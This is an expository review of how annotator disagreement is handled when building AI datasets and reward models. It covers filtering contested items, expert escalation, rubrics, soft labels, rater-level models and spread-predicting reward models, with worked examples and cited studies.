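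Gao and colleagues' results show that losing sound pairs can hurt a model. The pairs near their cut-off included correct arithmetic and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. The Mistral model scored 14.5% on a school maths test after training on the easiest half of the pairs, compared with 30.4% after training on all of them. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and keeping 60% of the pairs brought the score back to 28.6%. The other three models lost much less or nothing.

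### When removal moves the line

Suppose posts are spread evenly along a scale of insult from 0 to 10, and a large panel judges each one. Seventy percent of raters call a post abusive if it scores above 4, and the other 30% do so only if it scores above 8. A classifier trained on the majority labels learns a threshold of 4.

Every post between 4 and 8 has a 70–30 vote, so a filter that requires 80% agreement removes them all, leaving normal posts below 4 and abusive posts above 8. Many classifiers put their boundary roughly midway between the two groups, which is now 6. The new classifier therefore passes posts between 4 and 6 as normal, although 70% of people call them abusive. Giving the disputed posts a weight of 0.4 each instead of removing them would have avoided this, because they would still keep the boundary at 4.

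Now suppose that all raters share a cut-off of 5 and make small random errors, so that only posts between 4 and 6 split the vote. The filter leaves normal posts below 4 and abusive posts above 6. The line stays at the midpoint, 5, because the removed posts lay evenly on both sides of it.

Even then, the classifier can become overconfident. Suppose three people judge each post, and the filter keeps only posts with unanimous votes. If 60% of people would call a certain kind of post abusive, all three will vote "abusive" with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and "normal" with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. About 77% of the posts of this kind that remain are therefore labeled "abusive", and the classifier learns that probability instead of 60%.

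### Arguments for and against removal

Removing a contested item frees raters to label new ones, since establishing a reliable majority on a hard item can take hundreds of raters. But finding the split already took several votes, and removal discards the information those votes give about the size of the reward gap.

Down-weighting or removing contested cases also gives a cleaner signal, at least for easy items. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's experiment, leaving out the hard words made the classifier slightly better on easy words and slightly worse on hard ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on which items matter when the classifier is used.

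A better argument for removal is that it avoids arbitrary verdicts. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a game about overthrowing the government, dropping the pair at least does not teach the chatbot that one side was right. But users will still make such requests, and the chatbot will respond by extrapolating from clearer cases, as the classifier did when its line moved to 6. Strict filters leave very little to extrapolate from. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required difference in ratings from one point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The average rating of the rejected replies fell from 3.70 to 0.92, so the remaining pairs mostly compared good replies with terrible ones.

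Defenders of removal can reasonably argue that a written policy, rather than a narrow vote, should settle such cases. But someone then has to label the borderline examples again under that policy.

Removing contested cases can also erase minority standards. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are pure annotation error. A filter that drops every disputed pair in these datasets therefore discards at least three real differences for each mistake it removes.

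Removing raters instead of items has a similar effect. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common filters on two datasets with known spammers, people who click through without doing the task. In one dataset, 19 of 123 raters were spammers. The filters often removed honest dissenters, because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Many of the other spammers gave the same answer every time, and a rater who always says "no" agrees with the others quite often. CrowdTruth, a method that Aroyo and Welty designed with disagreement in mind, reduced the variety of opinion fastest. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their answers.

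A more selective filter might meet this objection. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove random errors while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. On artificial data, it recovered the true labels better than standard methods. But it can only protect groups that the developer has recorded, and it may still treat a standard that cuts across those groups as noise.

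Removing contested items from a test raises a model's score without improving the model. The classifiers trained on HateXplain did much worse on disputed posts. They would score about 69% on a test in which half the posts are disputed, and about 82% if those posts were removed.

Measures of label quality can rise in the same way. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which one of three annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 items. On those 184 items, agreement between the other two was 0.49, compared with 0.38 overall. The third annotator had apparently picked passages on which people tend to agree, and the other two had not judged them any differently.

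There is also a fair case for excluding disputed items from test scores. Another panel might reverse many of their labels, so a low score on them is weak evidence about the classifier. Publishing separate scores for agreed and disputed items, with the share of each, would let readers see both problems.

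## Sending hard cases to further review

A developer can pay for further review of a disputed item instead of discarding it. Expert time is expensive, so most projects review only some of their items. The benefit depends on which items they pick and on whether reviewers learn anything the first raters did not know.

### From two labels to a ruling

A typical escalation procedure starts with two raters who label an item without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their label stands. If they differ, someone finds out why. When information is missing, the project team adds it and the raters judge again. When the raters had the same information, they discuss the case. If they still disagree, a senior specialist decides and writes down the reason, or records that nobody can decide the item yet.

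Zhai and colleagues used a more elaborate version to review Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists first judged the question, answer and explanation separately and added short notes. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times each, and a judging model compared their answers with the key. In-house experts weighed all this evidence and accepted a question unchanged only if they found its wording and answer sound and saw no serious ambiguity.

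Questions that looked faulty but repairable went to a second stage, where two teams of experts worked on each one independently. Each team corrected the wording first, then the worked solution, then the final answer, and noted its changes. If a repair would have altered what the question was meant to test, the team marked the question as beyond repair. AI models suggested further versions, and in-house experts then chose one version or combined several. Questions still in doubt went into the undecided set and were labeled with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

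Zhai and colleagues left so many questions undecided because they thought keeping a faulty question did more harm than leaving out a sound one. A faulty question distorts comparisons between models, while leaving out a sound one only makes the test smaller. They therefore required positive evidence that a question was sound, not just the absence of a known fault. This reasoning suits a test better than a training set, where leaving out hard items can also shift the decision boundary that a model learns.

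### What the trigger misses

Items usually go to further review when two raters disagree, but on hard items, agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. Suppose each rater is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no item, and they judge independently. Both are right with probability 0.55², or 30.25%, and both are wrong with probability 0.45², or 20.25%. They therefore agree on 50.5% of the items, and 0.2025 / 0.505, or 40%, of those agreements are wrong. Even if the senior reviewer never makes a mistake, about a fifth of the hard items will keep a wrong label because they are never sent to review.

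Now suppose a project has 1,000 items. On 900 of them each rater is right 95% of the time, and on the other 100 each is right 55% of the time. The expected results are:

| | 900 easier items | 100 hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree, so the item goes to review | 86 | 50 |
| Raters agree on the right label | 812 | 30 |
| Raters agree on the wrong label | 2 | 20 |

Reviewers spend most of their time on easier items where one rater made a mistake. The procedure makes the dataset more accurate overall, but about 20 of the 22 wrong labels that nobody reviews are on hard items, where the raters were weakest.

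A third rater helps somewhat. If any split among the three triggers a review, 74% of hard items go to review instead of half. But 35% of the unanimous verdicts on hard items are still wrong, and the share is higher if the raters have the same misconception.

A project can estimate how much it is missing by reviewing a random sample of the items on which raters agreed. It can also add a trigger for review that does not depend on the raters. In the review of Humanity's Last Exam, a question that several strong models all failed could go back to the experts, who checked for a wrong answer key or an unstated convention. Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was correct, which is sensible because at least one classifier repeated the annotators' mistake on most of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs.

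### What discussion resolves

Experts who disagree can often reach a joint answer by talking. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues studied three certified technologists who score sleep recordings. Working alone, each technologist assigned one of five sleep stages to every 30-second segment of eight two-hour recordings, 1,920 segments in all. They disagreed on 29% of the segments.

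The researchers chose 30 disputed segments that covered several kinds of transition between stages, in both healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. The technologists discussed these in person, with no time limit and no requirement to agree. They could declare a segment irresolvable, but all 30 discussions ended in a unanimous decision.

Discussion often produced a different label from the one a majority vote would have given. Cohen's kappa between the two was only 0.54, which means they differed on roughly a third of the segments if chance agreement was about 25%. The three technologists' first labels agreed with the discussed labels at 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02. Some low values were inevitable, because at least one person's first label had to differ from the final one in every disputed segment.

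Many of the disputes had ordinary causes. Some segments contained more than one sleep stage, and the technologists differed over which one dominated. In other cases they had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same wave looked bigger to one than to another. For three of the 30 segments, the technologists said their answer depended on how many times they had gone through the recording, because later parts reveal a patient's individual patterns. Three disputes, which may include some of those, disappeared once the group had settled a nearby earlier segment. A project could save time by finding such earlier segments and reviewing them first.

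Discussion also seems to help reviewers catch things that a vote would miss. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of eye photographs in which specialists who met in person caught substantially more cases of disease than a majority vote did. Discussing a small part of that dataset was enough to make a model easier to tune, so a project can benefit without discussing every item.

### Adding context where it is missing

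Discussion cannot supply a fact that nobody in the room has. In HealthBench, missing information seems to cause more disagreement than real medical uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had sorted the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty (95% interval) |
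|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds are the number of disputed cases for each undisputed one, about 0.39 in the bottom row and 0.15 in the top row. Surprisingly, medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, perhaps because physicians who do not know the best treatment can still agree that a good reply should admit the doubt.

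Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, if adding the missing context brought the bottom row down to 13.2%, disagreement across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. Nobody added the context and asked the physicians again, so the size of the benefit is a guess. Some of the difference may also come from the criteria, since physicians disagreed more than usual about whether a reply had sought enough context.

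Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, did run such an experiment, with crowd workers. They measured why an item was uncertain and chose the remedy accordingly. Each worker marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range shows that the worker is unsure, which Chen and Zhang count as ambiguity. Narrow ranges in different places show that workers are confident but disagree. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, an item needs context if two workers mark 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9, but discussion if they mark 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.9. The disagreement score also corrects for chance, because wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones.

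The workers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. To provide context, Chen and Zhang showed new workers a sentence using each word, or the comment the writer was replying to. Small groups also discussed their differences on each item and wrote a guideline for similar cases. Chen and Zhang then gave these guidelines to new workers, which is a harder test than asking whether the people in the discussions now agree.

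| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context: change in ambiguity, most ambiguous tenth of items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines: change in disagreement, most disputed tenth of items | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context: change in disagreement, all items | +2.1% | +3.5% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five. Items with extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when new people rate them, so some improvement would have appeared without any remedy. The mismatched remedies provide a rough check on this. Guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones. The matched remedies therefore probably helped.

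Across all items, the evidence for matching is weaker. Chen and Zhang simulated a project that gives context to the most ambiguous tenth, guidelines to the most disputed tenth, and nothing to the rest. Both average scores fell, but the drops were not statistically significant. Guidelines alone had no significant effect when applied to every item, and on the most disputed word pairs they made workers less sure of their ratings. One guideline for toxicity reads, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." Workers who follow it must still decide whether a remark is condescending.

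### Finding hard cases in advance

If a program could predict which items will divide raters, a project could send those items straight to specialists. Such predictions work much better for some tasks than for others. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a result from Raghu and colleagues, whose model ranked a disputed eye scan above an undisputed one 78% of the time. The model that used surface features of HealthBench cases ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time.

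For a rough estimate, suppose 22.5% of cases are disputed, as in HealthBench, and the model's ratings of disputed and undisputed cases follow bell curves of equal width. A project that reviews the fifth of its cases that the model rates most likely to be disputed would then catch about 47% of the disputed ones with the eye-scan score of 0.78, and about 27% with the HealthBench score of 0.58. Picking a fifth at random would catch 20%. Prediction could therefore save a good deal of expert time on eye scans but very little on HealthBench replies.

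Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that grading a scan is a more standardised task, in which the model can detect difficulty in the image itself. In HealthBench, it may be unclear whether a reply meets a criterion even when both are clear on their own.

Models are more useful for finding wrong labels than for predicting disputes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) combined the judgments of four language models, each given four prompts, on whether one text was factually consistent with another. Two experts re-examined every item on which the models contradicted the original label. The experts first worked separately, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, then discussed their differences.

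| Dataset | Models contradicted the label | Experts found the label wrong | Share of contradictions that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so a project with little expert time can have experts review those labels first. In one case, the source text named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was wrongly labeled inconsistent with it. The models gave a 98% probability that the sentence was consistent.

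Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label whenever the models agreed with it, so they could not find errors that the models and the annotators shared. Relying on disagreement between two raters misses shared errors in the same way. The experts were two of the paper's authors, but hiding the labels from them reduced the risk of bias.

Unusually low confidence may point to a different kind of fault, an ambiguous question. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points. That shift is too small to identify individual ambiguous questions reliably.

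### Do detailed rubrics settle disputes?

Another approach is to settle disputes before anyone starts judging, by replacing a broad question with many narrow ones. *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Professionals wrote the criteria, and each one had to cover a single point, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to give the same verdict.

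One task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. One criterion in its rubric requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers and carries the maximum weight of 10. Raters can easily check whether an answer meets it. But another expert might have required two triggers or given them less weight, and the rubric's writer decides this before the raters start.

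To check the criteria, Akyürek and colleagues asked other experts to mark each one "agree" or "disagree" and give a short written reason. The experts accepted 93.9% of them. This is reassuring about the individual criteria, but approving a finished criterion is easier than arriving at it independently. A stricter test would be to have two experts write rubrics for the same task separately, and then to compare the resulting scores.

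Experts can also accept a criterion and still disagree about whether a reply meets it. When two experts judged the same replies to 101 tasks, their agreement was only 0.589 on Cohen's kappa. Rewording the criteria may not help much. In HealthBench, criteria with more evaluative language produced more disagreement, but a model based on the criteria's wording and the replies' length explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

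A rubric can also produce orderly scores that miss what experts value. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 51 lawyers 30 realistic legal tasks. An AI model had been instructed to write replies at three levels of quality, varying in traits such as depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three replies with an expert-written rubric or compared such replies in pairs.

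| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order of quality, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Better-intended reply came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlation pools many lawyers' verdicts before ranking the three levels, so it makes the gap look larger than it is for any single judgement. Even so, the rubrics did poorly. When two replies were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same points about three-quarters of the time, so most criteria did not distinguish the levels.

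The better-intended replies were usually longer, which complicates this result. In a follow-up, lawyers compared pairs in which the researchers had reversed which reply was longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better-intended replies. Without that share, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' figure, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good reply as much as being shorter hurts it. A longer legal analysis may also actually be better if it covers more exceptions. Lawyers still disagreed when choosing between two replies, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time.

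The case for rubrics is stronger when a model does the judging. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge on spreadsheets for tasks such as valuing a company. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with those of human experts when it had only a coarse guide by someone without financial training. The correlation rose to 0.62 when the judge had detailed rubrics by a finance professional, containing up to 140 criteria, though it still scored the models' work higher than the experts did. Because the experts had used the same rubrics, the improvement shows that the judge came closer to applying them as people do, but not that the rubrics reward the right things.

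A developer can therefore use a rubric to make judgements more consistent, but somebody must first choose the standard.

### Is a senior decision just one more opinion?

The main objection to escalation is that a senior reviewer may just add another opinion, which then gets more weight. When three psychiatrists scored mental-health replies, rater C applied a strict standard for boundaries and rater A a lenient one. If either had been the senior reviewer, their standard would have prevailed, but their seniority would not have shown that it was right.

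Unanimous agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that a label is correct either. The sleep technologists had no independent measurement of the true sleep stage, and Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that some segments may not have a true stage. The brain can take minutes to change states, and different regions can be in different states at once. The researchers also cite an experiment on hiring decisions in which people gave various reasons for changing their minds, from genuine agreement to appeasement. A senior person in the room could make appeasement more likely.

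The best reply is that readers can check a written reason in a way they can't check a bare label. When Zhai and colleagues changed the location of the damage in the eye-nerve question to the midbrain, they gave an anatomical reason that any neurologist can verify. Their ruling on text-generating models is more debatable, but they gave a reason for that too, so critics can see exactly where to object.

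A project can also test a precedent by giving the ruling and its reason to new raters, showing them similar items, and measuring whether they agree more often than raters who have not seen it. Chen and Zhang's experiment was a test of this kind. Raters given the guidelines agreed more often on the most disputed items, but not across the whole set. If new raters cannot apply a ruling to similar items, it has settled only the original one.

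A whole team can consistently apply a mistaken precedent, so difficult items still need outside evidence. For a contested item, a consistent policy may be the most a developer can achieve. Critics can then see from the written reason which value the developer put first.

Like a majority label, a ruling hides the split that led to it. The developer can keep that information by storing the original votes with the ruling.

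## Training on the disagreement itself

A developer who keeps the original votes can train a model to predict them. The simplest way is to train it to predict the share of raters who chose each label. More detailed designs predict each rater's answer separately, or give a reply a range of scores instead of one.

### Soft labels

Suppose 62% of raters say that a statement follows from a text, 25% say that it neither follows nor conflicts, and 13% say that it conflicts. Soft-label training uses the cross-entropy loss

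loss = −Σ q_c ln p_c

where q_c is the share of raters who chose label c, p_c is the probability the model gives that label, and the sum runs over all labels. A model that answers 62%, 25% and 13% has a loss of 0.91, the lowest possible for this item. A model that answers 98%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 1.76. If training used only the majority label, the losses would be 0.48 and 0.02, so the overconfident model would look better.

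The best-known early test was by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019). *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* describes how they collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, to make a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They trained eight kinds of classifier on either the share of votes each label received or the single official label. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar pictures, such as zebras that counted as horses. It also made the classifiers much less confident in their wrong answers, with only a slight loss of confidence in the right ones.

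These photographs have correct labels, so vote shares can help even when there is a right answer. If some people mistake a cat for a dog and nobody mistakes it for a truck, the votes show which objects look alike.

A sceptic might reply that any softening of the labels would do. Label smoothing, for example, takes a fixed amount of probability from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all the options, which costs nothing. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared the two methods on 3,113 of the sentence pairs for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 votes each:

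| Training labels | Agreement with the majority label | Distance from the raters' shares | Correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed label (best of five settings on each measure) | 77.5% | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Vote shares | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing lowered the model's confidence on every item, but the model learned which items divide people only when it was trained on vote shares. The strongest smoothing did slightly better than vote shares on the most disputed third of items, but had more than twice the error on the clearest third. The advantage of vote shares also held when Kohli trained on votes from 80 raters and tested against the other 20.

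The differences in accuracy were not significant. A developer who only needs the majority label may therefore gain little from soft labels. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* cites a case in which majority labels gave better classification scores, though soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of human answers.

### The cost of estimating a split

If a share q of all possible raters would choose a label, the share among n randomly chosen raters has a standard error of

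√(q(1 − q) / n)

At an even split, this is 22 percentage points with five votes and 7 points with fifty. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. The table sets these errors beside Kohli's results, which show how much of the improvement from 100 votes per item a model kept with fewer:

| Votes per item | Standard error at an even split | Improvement kept in matching the shares | Improvement kept in ranking items by disagreement |
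|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 22 points | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 16 points | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 11 points | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 7 points | 98% | 98% |

A model can learn a lot from three votes per item because it combines information from similar items, so errors in their vote shares partly cancel out. Ranking items by how much people disagree takes more votes per item. The results for fewer votes probably look slightly too good, since Kohli decided when to stop training by using all 100 votes per item on a separate set of items.

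The same 50,000 votes could cover 10,000 items with five votes each or 1,000 items with fifty each. The first option seems better for training, where pooling helps, and the second for a test set, where the developer needs to know how the votes split on each item. Kohli did not compare such choices.

AI models are a poor substitute for more human votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label 1,000 items in each of three tasks, then compared the share of models choosing each label with the share among 100 people. The models estimated the human shares only about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human votes on the three tasks. On toxic comments, a different panel of 32 models was worth about 1.5 votes. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of the same kind would barely help. Li and colleagues estimate that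 even an unlimited number would be worth no more than about four votes on any of the first three tasks.

### Asking a language model to predict the split

Each of those models gave only its own label. A developer could instead ask a model what share of people would choose each label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that this usually worked better than asking for the most likely human label ten times and counting the answers. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

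The models did badly where people disagreed most. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues picked 200 items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. Ordinary chatbots that reasoned step by step missed the true share by 19 to 24 points on average, depending on the dataset. Always answering "50%" would have missed by at most 17 points on any of these items. The models were not told that the items were disputed, but detecting this was part of the task.

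Models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers did worse still, beating ordinary chatbots in only 18% of comparisons on these items. In most of the cases the researchers read, these models treated every annotator as applying the guidelines the same way. Training on mathematics and programming, where answers are usually right or wrong, would naturally encourage this.

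Training on real votes helped on most datasets. For hate speech, the predictions of a small model trained this way correlated at 0.55 with human disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. But for chatbot preferences, the small models' correlation was close to zero, while the best large model reached 0.23. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

More recent work suggests that models at least have trouble with the same texts as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between 13 language models and a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A mismatch between a model and a person can therefore help find disputed texts, but it does not measure how much people disagree about them.

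### Predicting each rater separately

A vote share does not show who disagreed. A rater-level model keeps that information by learning from every vote along with the identity of the person who cast it. Its loss is

loss = −Σ ln p(label | item, rater)

summed over all recorded votes. The model learns a numerical description of each rater, sometimes with help from details such as age or politics. It can then predict how each rater would label a new item, and the average of these predictions gives a vote share.

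In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) compared rater-level models with models trained on aggregated labels, using three collections of social media posts. The aggregated-label models were less confident on disputed posts, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between human agreement and confidence as dataset cartography measures it. On posts where an aggregated-label model had given the recorded label less than 50% probability, a rater-level model gave minority votes more probability than majority votes. They conclude that the rater-level model had learned from votes that aggregation discards.

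The result is weaker than it looks because two of the collections have only two labels. A model that gives the majority label less than 50% must then give the minority label more than 50%, so the ordinary model would show the same reversal on the same posts. The rater-level model's confidence also fell as disagreement rose, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.51.

Better evidence comes from Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*. Their method lets a developer choose whose predicted views decide a case. They used 107,620 online comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. To rule on a new comment, a developer fills a jury's seats by description, for example with six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit, predicts each juror's score, and computes

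verdict = median over juries of (mean predicted score of the jurors)

A model that predicted each juror's score separately was off by 0.62 points on average, while a standard model that predicted the same score for everyone was off by 1.05. Predicting scores separately also reduced the error in estimating the average score from 0.41 to 0.27.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries drawn in the dataset's proportions, and changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jurors affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. The method also requires data on the raters' backgrounds, which HateXplain, for example, does not include.

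The third round of Learning with Disagreements, a recurring contest, offers a broader test. Fifteen teams predicted vote shares, individual answers or both on four datasets (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The three best teams all predicted individual answers first and then added them up. The runners-up showed a language model examples of how each rater had labelled earlier items (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The winners also used such examples and found that the examples helped a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference.

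Results varied by dataset. In one, four people had labelled every sentence pair and explained their choices. The best system got 12% of individual answers wrong on that dataset, compared with 35% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. In another, 506 raters had labelled possibly ironic replies, and the best system got 29% wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline.

The best system's predicted vote shares for the ironic replies were off by about 21 points on average. Most replies had only about five raters, so the recorded shares would vary a lot by chance, and no system could have matched them closely. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every rater in the test had appeared in the training data. The contest therefore does not show how well these systems would predict the votes of new raters.

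### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by giving two replies similar scores, and on disputed pairs it often fails to do even that. One alternative is to give each reply an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which stands for how much people differ about it. If scores follow bell curves and are independent,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

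Zhang and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Diverging Preferences*. They treat a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits the probabilities of these verdicts to the raters' actual verdicts, and accounts for people's tendency to give similar replies similar scores.

In the following invented example, reply A leads by 0.5 points on average in both columns, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other:

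| Verdict | Small spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly preferred | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly preferred | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly preferred | 2% | 15% |
| B strongly preferred | less than 0.1% | 16% |

A single score gap would be 0.5 for both pairs, even though almost nobody prefers B in the first and nearly a third of people do in the second.

Zhang and colleagues compared the gap between the averages with the size of the spreads to find divisive pairs. Their model ranked a strongly disputed pair above an agreed one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the share of people giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Reward models with a single score reached 40% to 49%. The new model predicted which reply people prefer about as well as the single-score models did.

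Even 65% is modest. The bell-curve estimate used for HealthBench suggests that if 15% of pairs are strongly disputed, as in HelpSteer2, flagging 20% of all pairs would catch about 35% of the disputed ones.

Simple choices between replies also do not determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every μ and σ leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. To set the scale, they add two labels per reply, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second. Only μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 fit both figures. Zhang and colleagues' fixed limits for ties and strong preferences also set a scale. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the scale depends partly on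 those models' standards.

A single bell curve also cannot represent two groups of raters who disagree. If half the raters give a reply 1 and half give it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a score nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* avoids this by using a model that turns random noise into a plausible score. Running the model many times produces scores that can form several clusters. But when the training data contain only choices between replies, the method sets the same artificial score gap for every pair, so it learns less about how much people differ than it can from separate ratings.

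### Choosing a reply when people disagree

A chatbot that predicts a 60–40 split in preferences still has to send one reply. Following the majority pleases the most people, and for questions of taste the others lose little. In MultiPref, for example, raters disagreed over whether a 53-word or a 356-word reply better answered a question about choosing a gold or silver necklace as a gift. Someone who gets the length they didn't want is only slightly annoyed. Following the majority is harder to justify when the same people lose every time, or when the reply could hurt them.

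A more cautious rule ranks replies by their score from the least satisfied group, to avoid replies that any group rejects. Suppose 60% of people give reply A 5 points and reply B 4, while the other 40% give A 1 point and B 4. The majority prefers A, but this rule would choose B, which has the higher average (4 against 3.4) and which nobody dislikes. A developer can do something similar without defining groups, by subtracting part of the spread in a reply's scores from their average. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that scoring replies this way improved the model's decisions.

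This rule works less well when there is no reply like B. If ten groups each object independently to a tenth of replies, about 65% of replies will draw an objection from at least one group. A strict veto could therefore make a chatbot refuse most requests. A veto makes most sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm and a refusal would do little. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that methods designed for diverse users can still erase diversity if they reduce several acceptable replies to one target.

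The chatbot could also say that people disagree and explain why. This suits questions about values, where a user may want the arguments on each side. It would be misleading for a question with a right answer, and tiresome for someone who only wanted a recipe. The chatbot would also be wrong to present the 60–40 split as public opinion, since it describes only the raters.

Asking the user for context works best when the request is ambiguous. In HelpSteer2, one reply to the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" described the database program and the other showed its command line. Unclear requests like this contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined. A short question could settle many of these, though it takes the user's time and cannot resolve a dispute about values.

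Common tests may discourage chatbots from asking users what they mean. An AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings of an unclear request, but 6.9 to replies that asked what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues also found six unclear prompts in WildBench that one model had answered with a question. It lost five of those six comparisons.

The best choice depends on why people disagree, which developers can't learn from a vote share alone. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, annotators sometimes chose different emotions because a passage expressed both, and sometimes because they distinguished between the two emotions differently. Developers have a better chance of telling these cases apart if they collect a short reason with each vote.

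### Objections to learning from vote shares

An answer can win most of the votes and still be wrong. If 80% of physicists accepted the negative answer to the starlight question, soft labels would teach a model to favour that wrong answer. Vote shares did improve accuracy in CIFAR-10H on images with correct labels, but for most of those images, few people made the same mistake. The training target for an exam question should come from a proof or a corrected answer key. The votes are more useful as a sign that someone should check the key.

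Some votes do not reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's ratings of similar cases varied. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, with no clear divide between good and bad raters. Removing a few careless people would therefore still leave some unsettled opinions. Repeat judgements can help separate these from settled ones.

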